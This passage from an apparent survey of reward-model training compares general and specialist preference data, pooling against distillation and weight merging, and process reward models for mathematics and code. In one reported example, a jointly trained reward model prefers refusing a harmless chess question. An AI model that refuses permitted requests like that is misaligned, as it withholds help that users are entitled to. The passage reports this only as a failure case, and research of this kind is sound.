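Zhang and colleagues give two explanations for the gain on RewardBench. The first is that counselling data trains a model to detect hidden risks. When a user asks how to remove a spouse's appendix at home, the model trained without counselling data often scores an answer that complies higher, while the model trained with it scores a sympathetic but firm refusal higher. The second is that counselling data trains the model to reward sincere, emotionally rich writing. When a user asks to expand the sentence "It changed my life", the model trained without counselling data rewards generic, repetitive text.

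Both ideas are plausible. Avoiding harm is one of the seven principles, and a refusal that redirects the user to a professional would fit both counselling and RewardBench's safety section. But the evidence consists of selected examples. Zhang and colleagues mention improvements in the safety and chat sections without giving section scores, so readers can't tell how large the improvements are or whether scores in other sections fell.

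The gain may also be noise. The mixture beats pure HelpSteer2 by 0.8 points on RewardBench. In a separate experiment, adding all of PsyCoPref to HelpSteer2 raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 0.6 points, from 86.6% to 87.2%. But the model trained on HelpSteer2 alone scored 88.8% in the first experiment and 86.6% in the second, and this unexplained 2.2-point difference is larger than either gain. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 2.5 points from the added data, which is more promising but only one comparison.

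A simpler explanation is that HelpSteer2 has diminishing returns. If training on 5,000 of its pairs works almost as well as training on 10,000, replacing the other half with counselling pairs should barely lower the score, whatever those pairs contain. This is plausible because the small STEM part of HelpSteer3-Preference did about as well as the full dataset. Training a model on only 5,000 HelpSteer2 pairs would test this explanation. A RewardBench score of 89% would mean the counselling pairs had added almost nothing to general judgement, while a score of 85% would mean they had added several points.

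The safest conclusion is that half the general data could be removed without measurable harm to performance on RewardBench. This is useful to a developer with a fixed budget, even if counselling data does not improve a reward model's general judgement.

### Long-context comparisons added to 50,000 general pairs

*OpenGenAlign* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) covers answers based on long source material, another gap in general data. Its 33,000 training pairs are split equally between answering questions from web pages, describing restaurants from structured data, and summarising BBC articles. Twelve language models wrote the answers. OpenAI's o3 compared them on invented content, completeness, wordiness and, for the web questions, citation of sources, with most weight on the first two. In a sample, o3's labels matched the majority verdict of three people with journalism training 81% of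 the time.

Eight existing reward models scored 88.8% to 94.4% on RewardBench but only 72.9% to 78.1% on the long-context test. Zhang, Song and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice, once on 50,000 general pairs and once on the same 50,000 plus all 33,000 long-context pairs. They drew the general pairs at random from a larger mixture of chat, safety and reasoning data.

| Test | 50,000 general pairs | 50,000 general + 33,000 long-context |
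|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: chat | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| RewardBench: hard chat | 59.0 | 59.2 |
| RewardBench: safety | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| RewardBench: reasoning | 90.5 | 92.4 |
| RewardBench: average | 85.4 | 86.1 |
| Long-context test | 74.0 | 86.0 |

The second model was trained on 66% more data than the first and, with the same batch size and a single pass, took about 1,300 training steps instead of 780. Its gain of 0.7 points on RewardBench could come from the long-context pairs or from the extra training. Training a third model on 83,000 general pairs would separate these two effects, and the general mixture, with about 700,000 pairs, was large enough to do this.

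The 12-point gain on the long-context test is much harder to explain by the amount of data. A model trained on the 33,000 specialist pairs alone scored 85.9%, almost the same as the mixture, so the gain comes from the specialist data, and the 50,000 general pairs made almost no difference to specialist accuracy. Perhaps the model had already learned nearly all it could about o3's labels from the 33,000 pairs. With only 500 specialist pairs, adding general data might help or hurt more.

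Zhang, Song and colleagues also trained two policies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, one with their specialist-only reward model and one with the best existing reward model. With o3 as the judge, the first policy beat the starting model in 87.7% of comparisons and the second in 71.9%. Because o3 had also labelled the specialist pairs, it was likely to favour the first policy. They did not train a policy with the mixed reward model, so it is unknown whether mixing would have preserved the higher win rate.

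### General and legal comparisons combined

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) mixed much smaller datasets. A language model receives ten passages and a question about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. It should answer from the passages if they contain the answer and decline otherwise. Four models wrote the answers and another labelled them, which gave 940 training pairs. The general data is 1,600 pairs that test the same skills on other topics, so the two datasets differ more in topic than in criteria.

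Franzone and colleagues trained two language models with DPO, which makes each one an implicit reward model. On the legal test, they scored each answer by its average log-probability per token. The table shows percentage accuracy on 280 legal pairs.

| Training pairs | Ministral-8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 61.8 |
| 1,600 general | 67.6 | 66.4 |
| 940 legal | 61.9 | 63.6 |
| General + legal | 66.0 | 65.7 |
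| 940 legal, length-balanced | 81.8 | 81.1 |
| General + length-balanced legal | 84.9 | 81.4 |

General pairs alone seem to do better than legal pairs alone, and adding the original legal pairs to the general ones brings no improvement. With only 280 test pairs, each score has a margin of error of about five points, so the ranking of these combinations is uncertain, but the increase after length-balancing is far larger than this margin.

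The original legal pairs had an extreme length bias. When the passages contained the answer, the chosen answers averaged 94 tokens and the rejected refusals averaged 11. When the passages didn't contain it, the chosen refusals averaged 12 tokens and the rejected answers averaged 104. Franzone and colleagues had Ministral-8B rewrite the shorter response in such pairs. It expanded chosen refusals to two or three sentences and replaced rejected refusals with confident answers written without the passages.

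They conclude that the construction of the pairs matters more than their number. That may be true, but they rewrote the test pairs in the same way as the training pairs, which could account for much of the jump. In rewritten pairs that contain a refusal, the refusal is always the chosen answer, so a reward model can get them right by always preferring it, without checking whether the passages answer the question. In the original training pairs, refusals were rejected more often than chosen, so models trained on them had learned nearly the opposite of what the rewritten test rewards. A fair comparison would test every model on unaltered pairs and report results for answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

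On the general test, Ministral-8B scored 56.8% before training and 72.0% after training on general and length-balanced legal pairs, averaged over three runs. The reported results do not include a model trained on the general pairs alone, so they do not show whether adding the legal pairs helped or hurt general judgement.

### More legal data, but a weaker reward model

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared legal and general training data at a larger scale in *LegalRewardBench*, but did not mix the datasets. Their benchmark has 1,331 pairs on Chinese law, covering tasks from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. People with legal knowledge checked the pairs. They also built 39,000 legal training pairs, mostly from judicial exam questions. For each question, two language models wrote six answers, GPT-5.2 scored these against a reference answer, and the best and worst became a pair.

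All the models in the table are based on Qwen3-8B.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 6,000 legal pairs | 68.4 |
| Scalar reward model | 39,000 legal pairs | 73.0 |
| Language model asked to judge | No preference training | 75.7 |
| Scalar reward model | Skywork's general collection | 78.1 |
| Generative reward model | 39,000 legal pairs | 79.0 |

The scalar reward model trained only on law scores five points lower than the one trained on general data. It also scores lower than the original language model does when asked to compare the answers. Specialist data is therefore not always the better choice. The general dataset is far larger, though, so this result doesn't show that a general pair is more useful than a legal one. Legal training did help an older language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 65.8% when asked to compare the answers and about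 73% when trained as a scalar reward model.

These results look very different from those for counselling and long documents, where specialist pairs brought gains of 10 to 12 points. One likely reason is that the training pairs in those experiments resembled the test pairs more closely. PsyCoPref and OpenGenAlign each used the same procedure, pool of writers and AI judge for both sets of pairs. Huang and colleagues used different procedures. About 30 models wrote the benchmark answers, legal annotators wrote the marking criteria, and people checked the resulting labels. The training pairs were also about law, but different writers produced the answers and the criteria were partly different. Part of the benefit in the other experiments may therefore come from learning how one dataset was made, and a developer whose users differ from that dataset should expect a smaller gain.

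Huang and colleagues also raised the untrained Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 75.7% to 82.3% by giving it a reference answer alongside the two candidates, a larger gain than any of their training produced. This only works where someone has already written a correct answer, so it suits exam questions better than advice to a new client.

### Replacing general pairs or adding to them

PsyCoPref's fixed-budget experiment and OpenGenAlign's larger mixture answer different questions. Let A(g, s) be a reward model's accuracy on some test after training on g general and s specialist pairs. The two experiments measured

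replacement: A(5,000, 5,000) − A(10,000, 0)

addition: A(50,000, 33,000) − A(50,000, 0)

On RewardBench, the results were +0.8 and +0.7 points. On the specialist tests, they were +10.3 and +12.0.

A developer with a fixed budget for labels or computing may need to replace general pairs with specialist ones instead of adding to them. The result depends on how much the specialist pairs contribute and how much the removed general pairs were still contributing. Removing half of a small general dataset could seriously harm the reward model, while half of a large, repetitive dataset may be expendable.

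Addition is more common because most developers can download general pairs for free and have no reason to discard them. If general accuracy stays the same after the addition, the specialist pairs are safe to include. If it rises, the model is better, but the developer can't attribute the gain to the specialist content without a comparison to A(50,000 + 33,000, 0), where the added pairs are also general. Compared with training on specialist pairs alone, including general pairs lowered the specialist test score by 0.5 points in PsyCoPref, where they also replaced half the counselling data, and did not lower it in OpenGenAlign.

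Neither design removes a conflict between two sets of criteria, because an ordinary reward model still has to infer from the prompt which set applies. Geng and colleagues instead include the medical criterion in the reward model's input and turn each pair into several training examples, one per criterion. The same pair can then have different labels for empathy and safety without contradiction. In principle, general criteria could be added the same way.

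### How much specialist data to use

These experiments give little guidance on the best proportion of specialist pairs. Specialist pairs made up 40% of the OpenGenAlign mixture and 37% of the legal one, and neither team reported results for other proportions of the same data. PsyCoPref compared 0%, 50% and 100%. The 50% mixture had a clearly higher average score across the two tests than the other two, but 10% or 25% might have done just as well.

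Somewhat more evidence comes from instruction tuning, which trains a language model on example answers instead of comparisons. *Doctor Sun* (2025) trained a medical model that also reads images, using 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 general examples for every medical one. The 0.5 mixture was best on 11 of 20 measures of visual question answering, while more general data improved overall ability. A reward model learns from the differences between answers, so the same ratio may not suit it.

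The best proportion probably also depends on how many specialist pairs there are. If a developer has 500 expert pairs and 50,000 general ones, a random batch of 64 would contain fewer than one expert pair on average. Repeating each expert pair ten times would raise their share from 1% to 9%, or about six per batch, but the model might start to memorise them. Training on the expert pairs last, as Cheng and colleagues did with their personas, gives them more influence, but the model may forget the general criteria.

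None of the mixing experiments covers this case, because language models labelled all the specialist training pairs and experts at most checked samples. Real expert labels are also likely to be less clear-cut. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) reports that experts saw no significant difference in correctness in up to half of its medical pairs. Standard Bradley-Terry training would discard these ties, but the paper's method keeps them by adding a loss term that controls the difference between the scores of tied answers. Without that term, a developer with 500 expert judgements might have only 250 usable pairs. Training with several mixing proportions would take little compute at that size, but the developer would need to set aside enough expert pairs to tell the results apart. With 100 test pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so the developer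 could detect only a large difference between proportions.

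## Large mixtures and interference between domains

Developers of general-purpose reward models usually pool dozens of public datasets and train one model on all of them. They could instead train a separate model for each domain and send each prompt to the right one, but then they would have to maintain several models, and some prompts belong to two domains or to none. The choice depends on how much the data from one domain helps or harms performance in the others.

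### Forty million public pairs

The strongest evidence for pooling comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (July 2025), which gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on 26 million of them. The best of these models, built on Llama-3.1-8B, averages 85.8% on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open reward model, with 70 billion parameters, averages 73.8%. In reinforcement learning, a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the new model averages 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for one trained with an older Skywork reward model more than three times the new model's size.

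The team chose the 26 million pairs in two stages. In the first, language models described each pair: the type of task, whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was, and what a good answer should contain. Human annotators then checked some of the pairs. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves.

The team repeated a cycle of training and labelling eight times. In each cycle, they tested the current reward model on the human-checked pairs and looked for unlabelled pairs similar to the ones it got wrong or was unsure about. They retrieved eight similar pairs for each wrong answer and one for a correct answer given with 90% confidence. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. This stage produced about a million pairs.

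The second stage covered the remaining pairs without human labour. The team trained a separate "gold" reward model only on human-checked pairs. To stay in the dataset, a pair's original label had to agree with the gold model and with either the best first-stage reward model or the language-model judges. In a sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and with 92% of its reversals, where it judged the rejected answer to be better.

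### Curation and scale

The team compared several ways of preparing the first-stage data for an earlier version of the dataset.

| Training pairs after eight rounds | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| All collected pairs with their original labels | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus pairs with reversed labels | 83.0 |

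Filtering removes pairs, so the third model had less data than the first, yet it scored almost 7 points higher. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage did not raise the model's score above that of a model trained on the small starting set. More data did help once the labels were good. With the version of the data that had human-guided filtering, the score rose from 71.0 to 79.0 over the eight rounds. But 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of that version, were enough to beat the previous best open model.

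Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average score only slightly, from 71.0 to 71.4. With the written descriptions, they raised it to 72.1, and when they could also use search engines and language models, they raised it to 74.2. A developer with a small budget for labels may therefore gain more from better tools and guidelines than from more annotators.

The team trained a reward model on each of 39 public datasets and one on all of them together, without curation. The pooled model averaged 68.9%, just below the best single-dataset model (69.4%) and above the median one (65.7%). On each of the seven benchmarks, at least one single-dataset model did better than the pooled model. A model trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, for example, predicted chatbot users' votes better (69.4% against 65.5%) but did much worse on RM-Bench (58.4% against 70.2%).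 Pooling is thus a reasonable choice for a developer who can't tell in advance which dataset will suit the target. Several of the best "single" datasets are themselves mixtures, which also counts in favour of pooling.

The curated dataset is a weaker test of what happens when preferences conflict between domains. Annotators discarded pairs when they could not decide which response was better, and the filter removed or reversed labels that contradicted the gold model. If opposite properties are preferred in two domains, this filtering may remove one side of the conflict along with the errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* acknowledges that a single reward model may favour certain types of answer and that the annotation rules may miss minority preferences. The dataset also contains little creative writing (4.1%) and very little role-play (0.4%).

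### How two domains interfere

*DMoERM* (2024) compared pooling directly with training on one category at a time. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training pairs | Role-play | Chitchat | Text creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested category only | 56.7 | 54.3 | 58.1 |
| All three categories | 52.0 | 51.5 | 54.8 |

The pooled model was trained on every pair that the specialists were trained on, so this is negative transfer in all three categories. But all the scores are close to chance, and the losses might be quite different on tests with clearer labels.

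Conflicting criteria can cause such losses. Suppose a developer pools pairs from a homework site and a voice assistant. Homework labellers choose the detailed answer over the brief one in 90% of pairs. Voice users, who have to listen to the whole answer, choose the detailed one in only 20%. If the model can't tell the two domains apart and each supplies half the data, the detailed answer wins 55% of the training pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the detailed answer scores log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, higher than the brief one.

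That small difference lies between the specialists' scores, which would be 2.20 in favour of detail for homework and 1.39 against it for voice. But the pooled model prefers the detailed answer every time, so it is right on 90% of homework pairs and 20% of voice pairs. Which domain loses accuracy depends on the proportions of the mixture. With three voice pairs for every homework pair, detail wins only 37.5% of the time, so the model prefers the less detailed answer and is right on 10% of homework pairs and 80% of voice pairs.

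When there are more than two kinds of answer, the compromise can also affect which answer scores highest. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count when the model isn't given the context behind a preference. Borda count is a voting rule that gives an answer points for every alternative ranked below it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that this result assumes unlimited comparisons and a model flexible enough to represent any scores.

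Suppose the homework labellers rank four answers in this order: detailed, medium, a clumsily worded medium one, brief. The voice users rank them brief, medium, clumsy medium, detailed. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, the medium answer gets 4 points, the detailed and brief answers 3 each, and the clumsy one 2. A policy trained on these scores would learn to write medium-length answers, which neither group likes best.

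### When reading the prompt resolves the conflict

A reward model does read the prompt, so it can learn to reward detail in one domain and penalise it in another. Merely recognising the domain is not enough. Let d be 1 for a detailed answer and 0 for a brief one, and let t be 1 for a homework prompt and 0 for a voice prompt. Adding a bonus for homework prompts changes nothing, because both answers get it. The model needs a term that combines the prompt with the answer:

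r = w·d + v·d·t

With w = −1.39 and v = 3.58, detail lowers the score by 1.39 for voice prompts and raises it by 2.19 for homework prompts. These weights reproduce both groups' preferences almost exactly.

The model can learn this only if the prompts from the two sources differ. A prompt such as "How do volcanoes erupt?" could come from either source, and more data would not show which. Cheng and colleagues' persona pairs had the same problem, because the correct label for each question differed by persona. In such cases the developer has to add the missing information to the input, as Geng and colleagues did with their medical criteria.

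The model must also learn to use that information. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model for text, images, video and audio on 317,000 preference pairs, 69,000 of which state a criterion for choosing between the answers. On the paper's benchmark, where every pair comes with a written criterion, the model is 75.3% accurate on text answers. Without those 69,000 training pairs, accuracy falls to 54.9%, below the 61.4% of the original language model. Training only on pairs without a stated criterion apparently taught the model to ignore instructions about what to prefer.

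The same experiments suggest that domains interfere little when the input makes them easy to tell apart. A model trained only on text pairs scores 74.3% on text, one point less than the model trained on everything. On generated images and videos, the model trained on everything scores less than one point below a model trained only on image and video generation. But Jin and colleagues found that the model trained only on generated images and videos scores just 52.3% on text. It had no text pairs from which to learn that text needs different criteria, much as Bai and colleagues' models trained on only helpfulness or only harmlessness data had no examples of the other kind.

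### Conflicts during training

A model that could satisfy both domains may still fail to learn to do so. *RM-OPD*, from October 2026, calls this cross-domain interference and explains it through gradients, the directions in which training changes the model's weights. Let g_e be the gradient of the loss L_e in domain e, λ_e that domain's weight in the mixture, and η the learning rate. One small training step changes the loss in domain e by about

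ΔL_e ≈ −η [λ_e ‖g_e‖² + Σ λ_d ⟨g_e, g_d⟩], summed over all other domains d

The first term is the progress from the domain's own data. The second is the effect of the other domains, which is harmful when their gradients conflict with the domain's own, that is, when ⟨g_e, g_d⟩ is negative. For example, suppose mathematics and safety each have weight ½, the squared lengths of their gradients are 4 and 16, and the inner product of the gradients is −6. The mathematics loss then rises by η, because mathematics data contributes 2 to its progress and safety data contributes −3, while the safety loss falls by 5η. The average loss falls by 2η, so training appears to be going well even though the mathematics loss has risen.

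This account is incomplete. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) measured gradients while training policies on several domains and found them aligned in 9 of 16 runs. Even when they were aligned, the next update could do substantial damage. The formula holds only for very small steps, and *RM-OPD* infers the conflict from accuracy scores.

Experiments with policies do support the broader claim that joint training reduces performance. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), policies trained on chat and mathematics together consistently did worse than the best specialist in each domain. Even a policy trained on a mixture with 90% mathematics did not match one trained on mathematics alone.

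### Specialists distilled into one reward model

*RM-OPD* tries to avoid interference by training a separate reward model for each domain and then combining them. It uses 74,000 preference pairs, split almost equally between mathematics, code and safety. Each domain's model is a generative reward model, trained from a 7-billion-parameter language model with reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts.

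A fresh copy of the same language model, the student, then writes critiques of pairs from all three domains. The specialist for each pair's domain reads the student's critique and calculates how probable it finds each token. The training signal for a token is

a = log q − log p

where q is the specialist's probability and p the student's. If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student 0.3, the signal is 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the whole critique one reward, so a bad argument that happens to reach the right verdict gets full credit. Here the student gets feedback on every step.

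Mathematics critiques are long and account for 63% of all tokens, so *RM-OPD* reweights the loss to give each domain an equal share. It also provides each specialist with written criteria for its domain, such as a warning not to reward needless refusals, while the student has to learn these criteria from the specialists' probabilities.

The table gives average accuracy on 16 tests for two starting models. The specialists' average uses each one only in its own domain.

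| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.3 | 63.1 |
| Joint training | 71.5 | 72.7 |
| Distilled from specialists | 75.4 | 76.1 |
| Separate specialists | 77.4 | 75.1 |

Distillation beats joint training by 3 to 4 points, but whether the distilled model can replace the three specialists depends on the starting model. It scores 2 points below the specialists with Qwen and 1 point above them with DeepSeek.

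Joint training did better on a few tests. With Qwen, it was 0.3 points better than distillation on RM-Bench's code questions, which is effectively a tie. The jointly trained DeepSeek model scored 67.7% on RMB's creative writing pairs, compared with 65.0% for the distilled model. Neither model had been trained on creative writing, and the distilled one was 5.3 points ahead at picking the best of several texts. The jointly trained DeepSeek model also beat the safety specialist on RMB's safety pairs, 67.3% to 66.2%.

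*RM-OPD* looked for interference by adding one domain at a time to the joint training of the DeepSeek model. Each figure is an average over four tests.

| Joint training on | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.7 | 62.9 | 59.9 |
| Mathematics | 83.9 | 68.6 | 56.3 |
| Mathematics and code | 84.7 | 70.5 | 55.7 |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 81.8 | 71.8 | 75.2 |

Adding safety data lowers mathematics accuracy by about 3 points, which *RM-OPD* presents as interference. But differences between training runs can apparently be just as large. The model trained on mathematics alone scores 83.9%, while the separately trained mathematics specialist, which also had no data from other domains, scores 86.9%. Most of the other changes are positive. Mathematics data raises code accuracy by almost 6 points, and safety data raises it slightly.

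Keeping the domains apart explains only part of distillation's advantage. On the 12 tests used for this analysis, the distilled DeepSeek model leads the jointly trained one by 3.3 points. Removing the reweighting lowers the distilled model's score by 1.9 points, and removing the written criteria lowers it by 1.7. The jointly trained model had neither, and might have closed much of the gap with them.

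In one example, a user asks for the best way of "destroying my opponent in chess". One answer refuses and recommends sportsmanship, and the other gives brief strategic advice. The jointly trained model preferred the refusal because it treated "destroying" as a sign of harmful intent, even though the prompt makes clear that the user is talking about chess. The distilled model preferred the advice.

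Distillation also requires the specialists and the student to use the same tokenizer, and it assigns each pair to a single specialist even if the pair involves both code and safety. The student also learns its teachers' confident mistakes. Joint training may be adequate for generative models when domains don't conflict much, as with the full HelpSteer3-Preference mixture, which worked better for them than for scalar models.

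### Merging weights instead of data

Model merging combines models after training by averaging their weights. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, used it to add domain knowledge to a reward model without any preference pairs from the domain. They took a general reward model trained on UltraFeedback and a language model trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Both came from the same pretrained model, LLaMA-2-7B, so their weights corresponded one to one. For the main layers, the formula is

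θ_merged = λ·θ_domain + (1 − λ)·θ_reward

If a weight is 0.40 in the mathematics model and 0.20 in the reward model, then λ = 0.35 gives 0.27. The scoring layer comes unchanged from the reward model.

The table shows accuracy on parts of RewardBench with λ = 0.35. The last column gives the share of school mathematics problems solved when the reward model picks the best of 16 answers. MetaMath and MAmmoTH are mathematics models.

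| Reward model | Mathematics | Code | Hard chat | Safety | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 68.2 | 78.9 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 35.3 |
| Merged with MetaMath | 79.6 | 85.7 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 40.7 |
| Merged with MAmmoTH | 85.2 | 84.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 40.5 |
| Merged with a code model | 71.8 | 84.3 | 45.6 | 43.9 | – |

The gains in mathematics are large, but scores fall by up to 3 points on hard chat and about 1 point on safety. Merging with a mathematics model also improves code about as much as merging with the code model, so part of what transfers may be general reasoning. Merging with the code model did not improve the selection of programs from 16 attempts.

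Benchmark accuracy may overstate the benefit of merging. With a reward model based on Mistral, merging raised accuracy on RewardBench's math section from 55.0% to 85.0%, but best-of-16 performance only from 44.2% to 46.6%. In that section, the chosen answers are reference solutions and the rejected ones are GPT-4's mistakes, so the two also differ in style. The merged model may just give higher scores to the style of reference solutions.

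Lin and colleagues tried mixing weights (λ) from 0 to 1 and recommend 0.2 to 0.5, because accuracy falls when the domain model has too much weight. This is to be expected, because the scoring layer was fitted to the reward model's representations and can't reliably score very different ones. Choosing λ requires a small set of labelled pairs from the domain. Fine-tuning the reward model on such a set instead raised its RewardBench mathematics score by only half a point.

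Merging adds knowledge to the general reward model, which still supplies the criteria. It should therefore help when those criteria favour correct answers but the model lacks the knowledge to identify them, as in mathematics. It can't make a reward model put safety before warmth in medical advice. Lin and colleagues tested only mathematics and code, and did not train a policy with the merged models.

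Later work has used merging for other purposes. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) combines a text reward model with a model that processes images, to apply preferences learned from text to answers about images. *UMM-RM* (2025) trains a reward model with several expert components, then averages them into one ordinary network. The resulting model was harder for policies to exploit than a conventional reward model.

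*Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, found that when merging models, giving a domain's expert model more weight usually improves performance in that domain, but the losses in other domains are much less predictable. The team searched for good weights by hand, through trial and error, and more elaborate merging formulas brought no significant improvement.

*Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) compares merging, joint training and distillation for policies trained on tasks with checkable answers. Merging takes almost no compute if the specialists already exist. Joint training needs no specialists, but its results depend on how the developer divides the data between domains. Models learn fastest through distillation, but it takes the most compute overall, and the teachers limit how good the student can become. That limit may be looser for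 reward models, since the DeepSeek student in *RM-OPD* scored a point higher on average than its teachers.

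## Mathematics and code

Developers can often check answers in mathematics and programming automatically, so labels take little effort to produce. The criterion can also stay the same across the two fields, because a correct answer ranks above an incorrect one in both. This makes the two fields useful for studying transfer between different kinds of text when the criteria stay nearly the same.

### Process reward models

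Much of the evidence on transfer from mathematics comes from process reward models. For each step of a solution, such a model outputs a probability p that the step is correct. The training data label each step y as correct (1) or incorrect (0), and the loss over N labelled steps is

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the model gives a step a 0.9 probability of being correct, the step adds 0.11 to the sum if it is correct and 2.30 if it is incorrect. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss gives the scores a fixed scale.

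People labelled the steps in PRM800K, a widely used mathematics dataset. For Math-Shepherd, another mathematics dataset, a language model completed each partial solution several times, and the labels depend on how often it reached the right answer.

Process reward models are trained on labels that mark whether each step is correct rather than which answer people prefer, so experiments with them are only indirect evidence about preference data. They can show whether the ability to spot errors transfers to a new field, but not which of two correct proofs a reader would prefer.

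To compare whole solutions, developers usually take a solution's lowest step score as its overall score. They can then use best-of-N selection or weighted majority voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, while two give 15 and score 0.8 and 0.6. A plain majority vote picks 12, but the weighted vote picks 15, by 1.4 to 0.7. If the reward model gave every solution the same score, the weighted vote would match the plain one, so a useless reward model does little harm in weighted voting. Best-of-N selection with the same model would pick a solution at random.

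### Mathematics-trained models on 14 subjects

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five mathematics-trained process reward models on 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions. They used up to 150 questions per subject and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write the solutions. The table shows the accuracy of a plain majority vote over 16 solutions, then the change in percentage points from weighting the vote by each reward model's scores. Zeng and colleagues trained the VersaPRM model on all 14 subjects.

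| Subject | Majority vote (%) | Five mathematics-trained models (lowest to highest) | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +1.7 to +4.8 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +2.3 to +3.3 | +6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +0.5 to +2.0 | +7.5 |
| Computer science | 55.8 | +0.3 to +1.1 | +2.8 |
| Biology | 75.4 | −0.2 to +1.0 | +4.6 |
| Law | 35.9 | −0.2 to +1.3 | +7.9 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | −0.3 to +0.5 | +4.3 |

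The mathematics-trained models helped in mathematics and physics, but hardly at all in law or philosophy. One percentage point is only one or two questions, so most of the gains in the lower half of the table are hard to tell from zero. VersaPRM's results show room for improvement in those subjects. With best-of-N selection, the mathematics-trained models did not beat the plain majority vote outside mathematics.

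Zeng and colleagues made VersaPRM by training one of the mathematics-trained models on about 84,000 additional solutions to MMLU-Pro questions. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was given the correct answers and marked the first wrong step in each solution. Zeng and colleagues checked a small sample by hand and judged about three quarters of the solutions correctly labelled.

The comparison favours VersaPRM, because its training and test questions come from the same benchmark and the same language model wrote both sets of solutions. Zeng and colleagues tested whether familiarity with the format explained the gains by training two more models on equal-sized subsets of the new data, one with only mathematics and one with a random mix of subjects. The mixed model did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, so the variety of subjects seems to matter.

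### Mathematics-trained models on code

Chen, Wang and colleagues (June 2025) report much more encouraging results on transfer in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*. They trained two process reward models from the same language model, Qwen2.5-72B. One was trained on PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, with labels filtered by agreement between several language models. The other was trained on programming solutions that a language model had both written and labelled.

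Each reward model then picked the best of eight programs (four for QwQ-32B) on four code benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved, calculated from the reported scores.

| Writer of the programs | One attempt | Majority vote | Mathematics-trained | Code-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
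| QwQ-32B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematics-trained model did better in eight of the 12 comparisons, worse in two and equally well in two. The differences are small. With the 32-billion-parameter writer, the mathematics-trained model led by 2.5 points on HumanEval+, or four of the 164 problems. The results support the claim that the two models are about equally good, but not that mathematics is the better training data.

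Chen and colleagues suggest that the mathematics-trained model rewards reasoning patterns common to both fields. The solutions it selected in mathematics and code were more similar to each other than unselected ones were (30.95 against 26.75), on a measure based on a language model's gradients. It also gave high scores to answers that reconsider an earlier step. Reconsidering can be a sign of careful work, but wrong answers can contain the same phrases, so the similarity may partly reflect style.

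### Why the two results differ

In the first table, the mathematics-trained models gained only about a point or less on computer science. This does not necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues, because multiple-choice computer science questions often test knowledge, while a programming problem usually includes all the information needed to solve it.

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides data that fit this distinction. Trained annotators found the first error in solutions to MMLU-Pro science questions. Calculation errors made up 46.5% of the errors in chemistry and 18.4% in physics, but only 4.7% in biology and 3.0% in computer science. Wrong background knowledge accounted for 43.5% in biology and 27.1% in computer science. A reward model that had learned to check calculations but gained no new knowledge would help most in chemistry and physics, which is roughly what Zeng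 and colleagues found.

Sun and colleagues also tested how well 13 process reward models, most of them trained only on mathematics, could locate the first error in a solution. The models did far worse in science and logic than on a mathematics benchmark. This test involves no voting, so the voting method alone can't explain the weak transfer. However, the science and logic solutions are longer, averaging 13.7 steps compared with 7.1 in mathematics, which makes the first error harder to find. General language models also did worse outside mathematics, so part of the drop is probably due to a harder test.

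The underlying language model may matter as much as the subject. Chen and colleagues used one with 72 billion parameters, while those in the VersaPRM study had 7 or 8 billion. Two of the VersaPRM study's models were trained on the same PRM800K labels. The one built on a general Llama model gained 3.0 points in mathematics and 0.9 in subjects far from it, while the one built on a Qwen model specialised in mathematics gained 4.8 and 0.4. The 0.5-point difference in the distant subjects is tiny, but it would make sense if knowledge of law or history had to come from the underlying model.

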